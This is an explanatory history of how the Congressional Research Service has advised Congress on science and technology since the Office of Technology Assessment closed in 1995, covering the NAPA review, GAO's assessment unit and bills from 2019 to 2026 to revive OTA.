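# The Congressional Research Service as a science adviser to Congress since the Office of Technology Assessment closed

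## How CRS and OTA divided the work before 1995

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) is the department of the Library of Congress that does research for members and committees of the U.S. Congress. Its analysts answer questions from every congressional office, confidentially and without taking a party's side. From the early 1970s until 1995, CRS shared the job of advising Congress on science and technology with a smaller agency, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which wrote long studies of the likely effects of new technologies. Congress stopped funding OTA in 1995, and some of the members who wanted it closed argued that CRS could do the same work. Whether they were right depends on what each agency did while both were running.

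### CRS and its science division

CRS began in 1914 as the Legislative Reference Service. Congress wrote it into permanent law in 1946 and gave it the job of advising committees, gathering data and summarizing bills and hearings. The Legislative Reorganization Act of 1970 gave it its present name and greatly expanded its duties. Under the U.S. Code, when a committee asks, CRS must help it decide whether a bill is worth passing, estimate the probable effects of the bill and its alternatives, and compare other ways of getting the same result. At the start of each Congress, CRS must also give every committee a list of subjects that might be worth studying in depth. Individual members can also request research, and CRS can start work without a request.

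The Librarian of Congress appoints the director of CRS but must allow the service "complete research independence." The director can hire outside experts for up to a year or buy written studies from them, and a committee can authorize CRS to demand documents from federal agencies on its behalf. CRS therefore had the legal powers for a long study with outside help two years before OTA existed, but it had no set procedure for making one and no duty to publish the result. CRS works for Congress rather than the public, and Congress did not order the general release of its non-confidential reports until 2018.

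The Library set up a Science Policy Research Division within the service in 1964. Edward Wenk ran it until 1966, according to Discover LBJ's biographical note *Wenk, E. (Edward), 1920-*. By February 1975, when Physics Today published *Science-policy unit*, Charles Sheldon was in charge of five sections, covering aerospace and engineering, life sciences, earth sciences, information sciences, and management and policy. A psychologist who was also a pilot led the aerospace section, and a petroleum geologist handled the growing number of energy questions. Requests ranged from single facts to research reports that could take months or even years, and much of the division's work ended up in committee publications and members' speeches. CRS was thus already doing long studies in the 1970s, which gives some support to the later claim of duplication.

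### Why Congress wanted a second agency

The case for a new agency began with distrust of the executive branch. In a 1963 hearing, George Miller, who chaired the House science committee, complained that members had to take a great deal on faith when agencies brought them technical decisions. That August, Senator Edward Bartlett introduced a bill for a congressional Office of Science and Technology. He pointed out that committees often took expert testimony from the scientists who had conceived a program and would spend the money. Emilio Daddario, whose House subcommittee worked on the idea for most of the decade, made the same point in 1970. In the 1972 floor debate, Representative Chuck Mosher described Congress as "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by agency experts. *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a Congressional Research Service history updated in April 2020, collects these speeches.

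CRS already answered to Congress and not to the President, so these arguments weren't really complaints about CRS. Opponents of the bill noticed this. They worried about the cost of another bureaucracy, and some proposed giving the new functions to CRS or to Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office). In 1967, Daddario had also expected CRS's science division to write some of the assessments his subcommittee needed and the scientific community to write others.

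Congress found in the 1972 act that no existing legislative agency was properly designed to supply independent and timely information on the effects of technology. It did not explain in the findings what was wrong with the design, but a trial by the National Academy of Engineering, which reported to Daddario's committee in 1969, suggests part of the reason. After a trial involving nearly 50 people, the academy concluded that task forces of experts, assembled for one assessment at a time, could gather the data and propose strategies for government. This differed from having a permanent staff answering requests. Peter Blair, who later wrote a history of OTA, adds a political motive, writing that many people saw the new agency, along with the growth of CRS and GAO in the same years, as Congress reasserting itself against Richard Nixon.

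A few critics rejected technology assessment altogether. One academic told Daddario's subcommittee in 1970 that it was conceptually impossible because nobody can trace all of a technology's effects, even in hindsight, and that markets had guided technology well enough without it.

### What a technology assessment was

The term "technology assessment" never had a single agreed definition. In the 1972 act, Congress asked OTA for "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. Daddario's 1967 statement is a better guide to the method. Assessors look for the consequences people want, the ones they don't want, and the ones whose size nobody can yet judge. They trace both direct effects and the further effects those cause, then lay out the possible courses of action with the benefits and risks of each. OTA did this through long studies that followed a set method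 and were reviewed by outside experts. Ordinary policy analysis, by contrast, usually starts from a bill or a decision and works out what it would do.

Coal gasification, the conversion of coal into gas for fuel, was one of the subjects congressional offices brought to Sheldon's division in the mid-1970s. If a senator wanted to know whether the government should subsidize the first commercial plants, a CRS analyst could deliver a memorandum within a couple of weeks. It would cover what the pending bills would pay for, what the agencies already spent, the current cost estimates, and the arguments on each side. An OTA assessment of the same question might arrive a year and a half later. It would examine how much water the plants would use, what would happen to mining towns if the industry grew and then failed, whether subsidized gas would hold back other fuels, and what the government could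 do instead. The memorandum would help the senator with a vote the next month, but the assessment would help only if the decision was still open when it arrived or if Congress faced it again.

The boundary was less clear in practice than the definitions suggest. A survey for the National Science Foundation, described in 1975 by the chair of an American Bar Association section, found that ten times as many assessments began with a problem as with a new technology. Most assessments therefore began much as requests to CRS did.

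### How OTA made one

An OTA study normally began with a request from a committee chair, who could ask on his or her own behalf or for the senior minority member or a majority of the committee. OTA's governing board could also start a study, as could its director after consulting the board. An ordinary member could not request an OTA study but could call CRS at any time.

The request then went to the Technology Assessment Board, which decided whether OTA would take it on. The board had six senators and six representatives, half from each party, plus OTA's director, who had no vote. The chair alternated between the House and Senate with each new Congress. CRS had no comparable board. The board protected OTA from charges of serving one party, although critics later complained that it made the agency answerable to very few members.

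Next the director put together a project team of OTA staff and contractors. The contractors joined while the team and its outside panel were still deciding what the study should cover, which led to contract overruns. When senators asked about the overruns in 1979, OTA replied that most came from changes to the scope of the work after it had begun.

An advisory panel of outside experts and stakeholders followed the study, and outside reviewers then read the draft. Fred Wood, a former OTA staff member, called the participation of organized stakeholder groups a bedrock principle of the process, but conceded that it took time and could still fall short of full balance. The process generally took 18 months or longer. CRS, by contrast, completes most of its analytical work in hours, days or weeks, and takes several months for more complex reports.

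OTA delivered its finished reports to Congress and the public at the same time, according to a 1995 commentary in The Scientist. Its staff also gave briefings, testified, and wrote shorter background papers, sometimes while the main study was still under way.

OTA did not tell Congress what to do, and in this it was close to CRS. Blair describes OTA's assessments as designed to inform debate "without recommending specific policy actions," and they ended with a set of options and the likely results of each. In 2006 Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, contrasted this approach with that of the National Academies, the private scientific bodies that advise the government under a congressional charter. Their committees generally try to agree on a recommendation, while many members of Congress would rather have the pros and cons and decide for themselves. An OTA report could still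 take a firm position on a factual question, such as whether a weapon would work, and that caused the agency a lot of trouble.

Sheldon told Physics Today that OTA's studies were large, done by contractors, and much more expensive than his division's work, which was mostly quick and in-house. The 1972 act allowed the Librarian to lend CRS's services to OTA and gave the director of CRS a seat on OTA's advisory council. By 1975, Sheldon's staff were supplying much of OTA's technical support.

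OTA stayed small, and Congress capped its staff at 143 from fiscal year 1985 until it closed. Reported totals of around 200 in the early 1990s probably include contractors. OTA's last full-year appropriation, for fiscal 1995, was $21.97 million, of which Congress later took back about $0.7 million. CRS had $60.1 million that year to cover every subject Congress deals with. OTA produced about 750 publications in all, including background papers, case studies and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments.

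### The closure of 1995

Slowness was probably the most common complaint about OTA, among both its supporters and its opponents. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said in 2001 that too many reports arrived well after Congress had decided. Yet in OTA's early years, critics had faulted it for producing too many short analyses. Critics also objected to OTA's cost, at first over the contracts and then, in 1995, because the new Republican majority had promised to shrink government and wanted to start with Congress itself.

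The charge of bias centered on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned shield against ballistic missiles. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused at least one OTA division of putting the political goal of discrediting the shield ahead of balanced analysis. Experts from the missile defense program and from Los Alamos National Laboratory questioned the technical accuracy of the study at issue. OTA's director picked three analysts to review the study, and they told him not to withdraw it, though Heritage regarded all three as unsympathetic to missile defense. In the same paper, Heritage judged OTA's quality controls to be about as careful as those of its sister agencies, so the paper makes a weak case for abolition. But Democrats had controlled the House from OTA's founding until January 1995, and a Republican could reasonably wonder whether the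 agency had mainly answered Democrats' questions.

The argument against OTA that matters most for CRS was that it duplicated other agencies' work. Senator Jim Sasser raised it in 1979, a year after a House subcommittee reported that no other legislative agency could duplicate OTA's job. In 1995 Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee in charge of Congress's own budget, told the House that CRS had a science division and GAO had a science capability, and said, "They can do the same thing as OTA." His committee's report also listed the National Academies, university research programs and private institutions as substitutes.

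Packard was right that the division existed (CRS broke it up in 1999). But the charge that OTA duplicated CRS's work is hard to reconcile with the complaint that OTA was slower. CRS was faster mainly because most of its work was not technology assessment. Taking over OTA's studies would have brought the same delays unless CRS dropped the panels and reviews, in which case it would no longer have been doing the same kind of work. Senator Daniel Inouye objected on practical grounds that CRS was already busy with members' requests and that the remaining agencies faced smaller budgets, more duties or both.

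Representative Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, responded to the duplication argument by proposing to move OTA into CRS with $15 million a year. Henry Hyde, who supported the proposal, said it would cut 50 of 190 jobs and keep OTA's function. *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995), from AIP's FYI, reported the following week that the voting was chaotic. On June 21 the House adopted Houghton's language by 228 to 201, then rejected the amendment containing it by 213 to 214, amid accusations that the leadership had ignored two Democrats who were trying to vote. The next day the leaders threw out the second result, and the House approved the money by 220 to 204. The Congressional Research Service history states that the transfer "was not passed"; the House did pass it, but the final law did not include it.

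The Senate stopped the House's plan to merge OTA into CRS. The Senate Committee on Appropriations wrote in *Legislative Branch Appropriations, 1996* (1995) that the two agencies differed in purpose, procedure, method and governance, and that a merger would "substantially harm" CRS. The House had raised CRS's budget to $75.1 million to pay for the transfer, partly by cutting the rest of the Library of Congress. The Senate committee returned it to the 1995 figure of $60.1 million. Senator Ernest Hollings's attempt to save OTA failed on July 20 by 54 votes to 45, and House negotiators then accepted the Senate's position, as COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995) reported. OTA closed on September 29, the date Houghton had given the House a day earlier in *In Memoriam* (1995), a tribute to OTA's staff.

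CRS got almost nothing out of this. The plan to move OTA's analysts was lost along with the $15 million. The Senate Committee on Appropriations wanted the Library to have its pick of OTA's books, computers and office equipment, and was particularly interested in CRS getting them. Congress gave CRS no new duty, and as of 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service history, it had never directed CRS to carry out technology assessments.

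## What CRS took on and what it lost, 1995 to 2018

Peter Blair (2019), in *Effective Science and Technology Advice for Congress*, told the House science committee that the National Academies, CRS and GAO had each picked up a modest share of OTA's work, but that CRS had "never really aspired to fill the analysis gap." Blair had been an assistant director of OTA and by then worked for the National Academies, so he had reasons to rate both organizations highly. Congress also didn't search very hard for a substitute. Its requests to the National Academies doubled after OTA closed, then fell back to their usual level the next year.

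Individual OTA analysts may have found jobs at CRS on their own, but there is no record of a transfer of staff or unfinished studies. The best-documented move was Richard Rowberg's in 1986, nine years before OTA closed. In an essay comparing how OTA, CRS and the National Academies prepared their reports, Rowberg (2016) recalls joining CRS after ten years at OTA. He found that nobody at CRS knew OTA included the salaries of its permanent staff in project budgets, which was the main reason its studies looked so expensive.

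### The end of the science division

In October 1998 Daniel Mulhollan, the director of CRS, told his staff that he would regroup the whole service into six research divisions. He gave his reasons in CRS's *CRS Director's Office Explains Reorganization* (1998). He said that bills drew on more disciplines than they used to, that members could now get research from larger outside bodies that could afford top talent, and that half of the people listening to him would be eligible to retire within five years. He wanted fewer divisions, with experts clustered around major policy issues. He also wanted economists and scientists to "work more closely with program and subject experts," though he didn't mention OTA.

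The Science Policy Research Division still existed in October 1997, when it produced *Analysis of Ten Selected Science and Technology Policy Studies* (Boesman 1997), a comparison of recent outside reports on research goals and budgets. CRS disbanded the division in 1999 and spread its staff among the new divisions. By October of that year, Rowberg was in the Resources, Science, and Industry Division, which produced *Department of Energy* (Behrens and Rowberg 1999), an analysis of plans to reorganize that department.

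Under Mulhollan's plan, this division handled natural resources, transportation, communications and general science policy, such as federal research. Health and medicine went to the Domestic Social Policy Division, defense went to a division for national security and international affairs, and constitutional and statutory questions went to the American Law Division. A committee asking about genetic testing might therefore need a health analyst, a lawyer and a specialist in research policy, each with a different boss.

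That arrangement isn't obviously worse for technology assessment, because tracing a technology's effects takes economists and lawyers as well as engineers. Mulhollan said he wanted more work across disciplines. But CRS no longer had a division chief responsible only for science who could assign several scientists to one long study. CRS did continue to produce general surveys. *Science and Technology Policy* (Smith 2005), for example, reviewed the science issues facing the 109th Congress, and Smith coordinated it from the Resources, Science, and Industry Division.

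### A smaller staff with fewer senior experts

CRS lost 238 positions, or 28 percent of its total, between 1979 and 2015, according to the National Academy of Public Administration's *Science and Technology Policy Assessment* (2019). That implies a fall from about 850 positions to about 610. In 2018 CRS had about 600 staff, including more than 400 analysts, lawyers and information professionals.

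What Congress did in 1995 doesn't account for the whole decline in CRS staff, though the published figures don't separate the losses before that year from those after it. *Rebuilding a Technology Assessment Office in Congress* (Graves 2018) gives a cut of 29 percent since 1985, which suggests that CRS lost almost nothing in the early 1980s. Mulhollan said in 1998 that the service had shrunk by more than 100 people in ten years. If CRS was about as large in 1988 as in 1979, fewer than 140 of the lost positions disappeared between 1998 and 2015. Mulhollan compared only the two ends of the decade, so it is unclear how many of the earlier 100 or so were lost before OTA closed. He also warned that CRS would keep shrinking if Congress cut its salary budget again, as it had for fiscal 1999.

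The National Academy of Public Administration notes that some people, including CRS staff, explained the cuts differently, crediting the internet and other technology with making the service more efficient. This plausibly explains part of the loss. By 1998 CRS was delivering reports through its website and sending legislative alerts by email, and congressional aides could look up statistics online without a librarian's help.

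OTA's closure is a much less convincing explanation for the loss of CRS's most senior experts. Under the 1970 act, CRS was to appoint specialists and senior specialists for special work for committees and members. In early 2011 the Federation of American Scientists quoted a former analyst who said that CRS had 18 senior specialists in 1988 but only four by then, all close to retirement. The number of specialists had dropped from 38 in the late 1980s to five. According to the same analyst, CRS hadn't hired a senior specialist since 1989, so the decline began well before OTA closed.

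The former analyst was anonymous and hostile to Mulhollan, accusing him of giving the vacant posts to administrators. A second analyst credited Mulhollan with saving CRS from cuts like GAO's. A third, still at CRS, doubted that congressional staff mainly wanted deep expertise and thought they often needed primers or short essays. The counts are specific, though, and they matter because a long technology assessment needs someone senior enough to run it.

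In December 2011, FAS reported further departures from CRS, which did not plan to fill the vacancies because of its budget. Its examples were two intelligence analysts and two positions covering Asia, so they are little evidence of changes in science staffing. A later page on the CRS website gave a total of about 450 analysts, attorneys and information professionals in five research divisions.

### What the remaining staff did

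In fiscal 2018 CRS answered 62,769 confidential requests from congressional offices. It also published 1,036 new products, updated 1,994 older ones and wrote 5,946 bill summaries. The number of requests wasn't unusual. The Congressional Research Service's *Fiscal Year 2016 Annual Report* (2017) reports more than 62,000 requests for custom analysis and research.

In 2018, CRS received 157 requests for each analyst, lawyer or information professional if it had 400 of them, or 139 if it had 450. That is roughly 150 requests per person a year, or about three a week.

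This average counts all requests equally, though one might take a librarian ten minutes and another might occupy several analysts for months. No published breakdown shows how many of the 62,769 requests concerned science. The average also omits work that wasn't a reply to a request, including new products and updates, which alone came to seven or eight per person. Harvard's Belfer Center reports that 8,600 congressional participants attended CRS seminars and training in 2017. It also counts 11,100 reports and other products for that year, evidently using a broader definition than the 2018 figures for new and updated products.

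### What Congress heard in 2006

The House Committee on Science held a hearing on scientific and technical advice for Congress on July 25, 2006, eleven years after the vote to close OTA. The witness list included no one from CRS, but the committee reprinted a CRS paper on options for technology assessment. The hearing record was published as *Scientific and Technical Advice for the U.S. Congress* (2006).

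Representative Rush Holt, a physicist from New Jersey, praised CRS for gathering current information from many sources and presenting it clearly. But he complained that Congress already had plenty of information and lacked the means to judge which of it was valid and useful. Members had told themselves in 1995 that CRS, the National Academies, think tanks and hearings would supply technical assessments, but he thought a decade of experience had proved them wrong. He asked for a permanent in-house office that any member could use.

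Jon Peha, a professor of electrical engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, said that broad, comprehensive assessments of technical subjects lay outside the traditional remit of CRS, GAO and the Congressional Budget Office, according to AIP's *Is Congress Getting the S&T Analysis It Needs?* (2006). He illustrated the need for them with the fight over net neutrality, the question of whether internet providers may favor some traffic. Advocates on every side had given misleading accounts of how the internet worked, and Peha couldn't separate substance from rhetoric until he had done his own assessment. A summary of what each side said, which CRS does well, would not have been enough.

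Al Teich of the American Association for the Advancement of Science also thought that Congress lacked adequate resources. Blair explained that the National Academies could not simply step in, because their volunteer committees took a long time and were less suited to comparing policies that involved value judgments.

The committee's Republican chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, had voted to keep OTA, but he was impatient with people who lamented its closing. To hear scientists talk, he said, one might think OTA had been "the only thing separating Congress from barbarianism." He suspected that much of their complaint was really about decisions they disliked, and that better advice wouldn't change the minds of members who ignored the advice they had. This is a serious objection to the whole case for a new office, but it doesn't apply to Peha's example, which concerned people who wanted to understand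 an issue and couldn't.

Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican who had requested OTA studies himself, said they always came late, often after the debate was over. He preferred to hire outside consultants. When he asked Holt for examples of assessments that Congress had gone without since 1995, Holt listed old OTA reports that members could still use, on subjects including vaccine reactions and electronic surveillance. These weren't evidence that CRS or anyone else had failed on a particular bill. Vernon Ehlers, a Michigan Republican who valued OTA, gave perhaps the fairest verdict of the day, that Congress had managed "not particularly well, but not particularly badly either."

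### The energy storage report of 2012

The best evidence that CRS could do OTA's kind of work is a 139-page report it completed in March 2012, *Energy Storage for Power Grids and Electric Transportation: A Technology Assessment*. The following month, FAS's *Technology Assessment at the Congressional Research Service*, a short post mainly about that report, argued that CRS was now meeting some of the need left by OTA's closure.

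CRS meant the report as a reference for policymakers that would summarize what was known about storing energy for the electric grid and for electric vehicles and, where possible, compare the technologies on the characteristics that mattered for widespread use. The report was much like an OTA study in its length and choice of subject. It began with a group of technologies rather than a bill, and it covered two industries that policymakers might otherwise have considered separately. But its stated aim was narrower than OTA's because it did not include the wider social effects of energy storage or options for Congress.

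Rowberg compares the methods of OTA and CRS using the example of a large study of the "smart" electric grid, including energy storage. OTA, with its advisory panel and outside reviewers, would have needed more than a year. The CRS team would probably have been specialists in renewable energy, energy economics and the environment, perhaps with a lawyer. They could have set out policy options, with arguments for and against, in six to nine months. But the technical detail would have depended on what they already knew, since CRS had little money for consulting outsiders.

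CRS did not require outside review. Rowberg says analysts could send a draft to outside experts if time allowed, which it seldom did. Every report had to pass CRS's own Review Office, but the reviewers weren't subject experts and mainly checked that the report was fair to all sides and contained no recommendation. In the table attached to his 2019 testimony, Blair gave CRS one point for peer review and OTA four. For timeliness, he gave CRS five and OTA three. The ratings are Blair's own judgment, but Rowberg's account supports them on both measures.

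Rowberg also wrote that a CRS report could draw conclusions. But he left CRS in 2002, and the former analyst quoted by FAS said that Mulhollan introduced a stricter standard of neutrality in 2003. According to the analyst, the new standard barred anyone at CRS from calling one position stronger than another, whatever the evidence. If that is accurate, CRS would have had trouble publishing a judgment like OTA's that a missile shield was unlikely to work as promised.

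CRS had one advantage over OTA. OTA teams broke up after delivering their reports, and the agency had no formal way to follow up, though its staff often helped informally. CRS analysts kept working on their subjects, could make limited updates as the facts changed, and were available to help committees write legislation.

Even so, CRS "seldom produces major reports," Blair wrote in a note to his table. The workload largely explains why. A study that occupied four analysts full time for six to nine months would take two to three years of labor. At the average rate for fiscal 2018, those analysts would otherwise have answered 300 to 450 requests from congressional offices.

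## The dispute over whether CRS can replace OTA, from 2018

In spring 2018 the House and Senate appropriations committees gave conflicting orders about science advice. The House committee, which had received dozens of requests to restore OTA's money, told CRS to hire the National Academy of Public Administration (NAPA) or a similar outside body to study what advice Congress already had and whether it needed a separate agency. The Senate committee encouraged GAO to open a more prominent science office and told it, not CRS, to commission a NAPA study. According to *GAO versus the ghost of OTA*, a 2019 article from the R Street Institute, this started a race between people who wanted OTA back and people who wanted GAO to do the job.

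In the final conference report, Congress assigned the study to CRS and the new office to GAO. GAO announced its science team in January 2019, nine months before NAPA finished the study. Congress had therefore started on one of the options before it received advice on which to choose.

### The NAPA review

CRS held the contract for a study of its own services, and the House committee had wanted CRS to help set the study's parameters. Nothing suggests that CRS steered the conclusions, which came from a panel of five fellows of the National Academy of Public Administration (NAPA). The choice of interviewees is a bigger worry. Thomas (2019) reported in *Study Complicates Campaign to Revive Congressional Technology Office* that NAPA interviewed 127 people, only 24 of them current congressional staffers. The only sitting member of Congress interviewed was Bill Foster, a physicist who wanted OTA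 back. The published list also includes 23 CRS employees. Many congressional offices never replied, and others said they were too busy to talk. Most of CRS's work is confidential, which also limited the study team's ability to check its quality.

The team used the interviews to identify six types of support that Congress needs, and the panel judged how well existing sources supplied each one. A "modest gap" means congressional offices wanted more than they were getting.

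| Type of support | Time | Length | Supplier in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick-turnaround support: short factual answers | One hour to three weeks | 1–5 pages | CRS |
| Networking: introductions to outside experts | Continuing | None | Modest gap |
| Consultative support: personal advice from an expert | Continuing | None | CRS, with a modest gap |
| Short- to medium-term reports | 1–12 months | 3–20 pages | CRS and GAO on occasion, with a modest gap |
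| Technology assessment | 12–24 months | 50–200 pages | GAO |
| Horizon scanning: systematic search for emerging technologies | 6–18 months | 20–60 pages | Nobody |

Demand across Congress was highest for quick answers, introductions and personal advice. Longer studies mattered mainly to the committees that write major legislation.

The panel found that CRS performs neither formal technology assessment nor horizon scanning. The word "formal" matters because CRS had put "technology assessment" in the title of its 2012 energy storage report, even though CRS doesn't require the set method and outside review in NAPA's definition. CRS analysts do some anticipatory work, but they look only two legislative cycles ahead, or about four years if a cycle means one Congress.

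In roughly the year before the review, CRS wrote or updated more than 150 products on scientific subjects, including naval railguns, telehealth for veterans and sea-level rise at military bases. Its confidential memoranda can come fairly close to assessment. A member might ask how Congress could regulate a large technology company, or bring a plan and ask what good and harm it would do. CRS then compares the options on their legal basis, likely effects, feasibility and political support.

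### The options NAPA scored

The panel compared three ways of filling the gaps, judging each on feasibility, viability and desirability. Feasibility covered cost and the time needed to start. Viability meant surviving political change and avoiding duplication. The panel gave the most weight to desirability, which meant meeting the needs that members and staff had described.

| Option | Feasibility | Viability | Desirability |
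|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen CRS and GAO | High | High | Medium |
| Create a new agency | Medium | Low | High |
| Strengthen CRS and GAO and add an advisory office | Medium | High | High |

The panel recommended both strengthening CRS and GAO and creating an advisory office. CRS would expand its quick-turnaround and consultative support and advertise it better, while GAO would do the technology assessments and medium-length reports. A new Office of the Congressional S&T Advisor, with about $5 million and up to ten staff, would recruit science advisers for committees and take over horizon scanning. The adviser would also chair a council to keep CRS and GAO from duplicating each other's work.

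The "new agency" in the comparison would have handled medium-length studies, horizon scanning and networking, while GAO kept technology assessment. Yet in a footnote the panel equated this agency with an OTA whose funding had been restored. The panel therefore never scored an OTA with its old function or a CRS that took on technology assessment.

This weakens the low viability score as evidence against OTA. The panel gave that score partly because it expected three agencies working on science to overlap, and an OTA that took over assessments from GAO might have overlapped less. The panel's other reason was that Congress can pass laws without a science agency, so the agency would be easy to cut. The same is true of the proposed adviser's office, yet that option scored high on viability. Yuri Beckelman, deputy chief of staff to Representative Mark Takano, complained at the review's launch that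 the adviser's office was "much less defendable" than an OTA with a bipartisan board. Beckelman wasn't neutral, since Takano was sponsoring a bill to update OTA, but the panel doesn't have a good answer to his objection.

### GAO's science team

By 2019, those who thought Congress could manage without OTA were relying on GAO for the long studies. GAO had been writing technology assessments since Congress ordered a pilot program in 2002. Its chief scientist, Tim Persons, said, "We've been doing that OTA mission since 2002." GAO's new Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics unit had about 70 staff in September 2019 and planned to double its staff within two or three years.

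A GAO assessment usually begins with a request from a committee's chair or senior minority member. The staff agree on a design, gather evidence from published research, interviews and expert meetings, and work out their main findings. They consult a panel of 15 to 25 outside experts on the scope and methods at the start and on the findings later. The National Academies generally help choose the panel. Panel members then review the draft. GAO's auditing standards don't apply to these studies, although the internal controls are much the same as for an audit.

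This is close to OTA's procedure, but GAO had completed only 18 assessments in 17 years and, unlike OTA's, none contained policy options. GAO planned to add them. The team's scientists also worked on audits, so the panel urged GAO to set up a core group that would work only on assessments and medium-length reports.

In *The Congressional Futures Office*, Tudor and Warner (2019) quote a Senate aide who had persuaded GAO to study facial recognition. GAO would need six to eight months just to staff the project, and the aide was doing the research alone in the meantime. GAO does studies that CRS has no procedure for, but CRS would have been more useful to an aide in that position.

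### The case against CRS as a substitute

*Science, Technology, and Democracy* (Graves and Schuman 2020), a paper for Harvard's Ash Center, contrasts CRS's brief summaries of existing research with OTA's multidisciplinary studies. Schuman had been a legislative attorney at CRS. Part of the difference comes from the flow of requests. CRS officials told NAPA that they aim never to miss a deadline or ignore a request, and an analyst who has to do that several times a week can't easily spend a year on one study.

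Defenders of CRS can argue that congressional offices value this reliability most, and the pattern of demand in the NAPA review supports them. But that is a reason to keep CRS as it is and have another body do the long studies. A better argument for giving CRS those studies is that managers can protect analysts' time, as the panel wanted GAO to do with its core group. CRS could do the same if Congress paid for extra analysts. Otherwise, the rest of the staff would have to answer the requests that the protected analysts no longer handled.

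Tudor and Warner's main complaint is that CRS analysts get their information almost entirely from written sources and don't talk with outside experts. That leaves CRS poorly placed to study new technologies, about which little has been written. They also quote a judgment that CRS's approach "tends to be reportorial rather than analytical." These criticisms are too sweeping, given the options memoranda that CRS staff described to NAPA and Richard Rowberg's recollection that analysts sent drafts to outsiders when they had time. Still, having an outsider occasionally read a draft doesn't replace an advisory panel, which can change a study's scope before anyone writes it.

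CRS already has the legal power to bring in outside experts, and the NAPA panel concluded that Congress could strengthen CRS without a new statute. But CRS lacks the money and perhaps the inclination. Tudor and Warner describe its culture as risk-averse, which would be harder to change than its budget.

Critics also doubt that CRS has enough technical specialists. The Belfer Center's *Building a 21st Century Congress*, published in September 2019, drew on the views of more than 140 people, including current and former congressional staffers. Many staffers regarded CRS analysts as generalists whose science reports were less specific than those from other organizations. They also praised CRS for compiling research quickly and for remembering what earlier Congresses had tried. The Belfer Center also says that CRS reports usually reach a single conclusion, which appears to conflict with CRS's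 practice of setting out options and avoiding recommendations.

CRS can still appoint senior specialists, and in 2019 it had at least one in science and technology, Eric Fischer, whom NAPA interviewed. Graves and Schuman wanted more such posts at CRS, but they thought that when money was short, Congress would gain more by building up technology assessment elsewhere.

The two agencies also differed in whom they served. OTA published studies that a bipartisan board of members had approved, so both sides of a debate could work from the same document. CRS answers any office in confidence, which lets a member ask an elementary question or try out an unpopular idea, but nobody outside the office can check the answer. CRS's general reports are public, but no bipartisan board chooses their subjects.

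The board had its own drawbacks. About a quarter of OTA's studies were for committees chaired by one of its members, and Tudor and Warner conclude that OTA's real client was the board rather than Congress as a whole. The Belfer Center notes that OTA was easier to cut because it had fewer customers than other agencies. Nearly every congressional office uses CRS, which is probably the best argument for giving it more to do. The NAPA panel also thought that science work would be safer inside CRS and GAO than in a new agency. CRS has avoided abolition, but it has lost more than a quarter of its positions since 1979.

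Tudor and Warner quote a description of CRS as a store of existing knowledge that does not analyze the future. Yet to show what Congress was unready for, they rely on a 2019 CRS report listing ten categories of science issues likely to come before lawmakers, from gene editing to water scarcity. CRS can evidently identify subjects a year or two ahead, but it doesn't search systematically for technologies that nobody in Congress is asking about yet. Most of NAPA's interviewees considered such a search less urgent than their other needs, though a few members and staff cared about it a great deal.

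### Whether Congress needs another OTA

Some of the sharpest critics of CRS didn't want the old OTA back either. Tudor and Warner point out that a typical OTA assessment was slow and, by the early 1990s, cost $500,000 in direct expenses. They argue that most decisions in Congress would gain nothing from a two-year study. If they are right, CRS can't replace OTA, but Congress may not need it to.

They think the main problem is absorptive capacity, the ability of members and staff to understand and use the advice they already get. Figures in the NAPA review support this. Full-time committee staff fell by 38 percent between 1981 and 2015, and only 17 of the 535 members in 2019 had a professional background related to science and technology, even counting four venture capitalists, though the count left out doctors. An office where nobody can read a 200-page assessment would probably get more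 from an hour with a CRS analyst. Tudor and Warner proposed a Congressional Futures Office that would serve all members and, among other things, quickly analyze the technical side of draft bills. The Belfer Center also proposed a new agency, with expert staff that offices could share and a duty to provide options.

Graves and Schuman preferred to divide the work between GAO and a smaller Technology Assessment Service. GAO would take over most of OTA's original mission, mainly on subjects involving federal programs and spending, while the new service would look further ahead and respond more nimbly. They judged in 2020 that GAO's team had "shown significant competence."

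Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, makes a different case for rebuilding OTA, writing that it gave lawmakers a source of information other than industry and that six of the largest technology companies now employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress. That is a good argument for independent advice, but CRS is independent of industry too. Choosing OTA over CRS also requires believing that Congress needs the kind of study CRS doesn't make.

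### Proposals to bring OTA back

Between 1995 and 2018, members of Congress tried to restore OTA's funding, create a new science body and expand existing agencies. They succeeded only in expanding GAO. Tudor and Warner report that votes on restoring OTA's funding split almost entirely along party lines.

In May 2019 House Democrats proposed $6 million to restart OTA, as Cahlink (2019) reported in *Democrats may revive think tank that Gingrich killed*, and the House approved the money that summer. Senate appropriators gave OTA nothing and funded GAO's team instead, saying they were waiting for the NAPA study, and OTA stayed closed. After a House science committee hearing that December, M. Anthony Mills and Zach Graves tried to win OTA more support on the right. They argued in the R Street Institute's *Options for Improved Science and Technology Advice for Congress* that conservatives had little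 to fear from experts in Congress, who can't write regulations but can help members oversee the agencies that do.

Congress acted on little of NAPA's recommendation. The GAO team was already operating when the panel reported. There is no record that Congress created the adviser's office or the coordinating council, or that the follow-up review due two years after the office opened took place. Horizon scanning was therefore never placed where the panel had proposed.

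In late 2026 the campaign picked up again, largely because of artificial intelligence. In *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad*, Tudor (2026) suggested reviving OTA, seven years after writing with Warner that simply reinstating it was the wrong answer. On October 29 Takano and four other House members, including the California Republican Jay Obernolte, introduced H.R. 10946, which would rebuild OTA as the Congressional Office of Technology. In *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*, Will (2026) reported that the office would track emerging trends, borrow scientists from universities and industry for up to a year, coordinate with CRS and GAO, and be required to answer questions within two weeks.

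The two-week deadline is a concession to the old complaint that OTA was slow, but it makes the new office's work overlap more with CRS's. In Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026), a press release, Takano promised members "informed and unbiased feedback on legislation," which CRS also provides. The charge of duplicating CRS was weak against OTA in 1995, but it would be stronger against an office that had to answer within two weeks, unless its answers were much more technical than CRS's.

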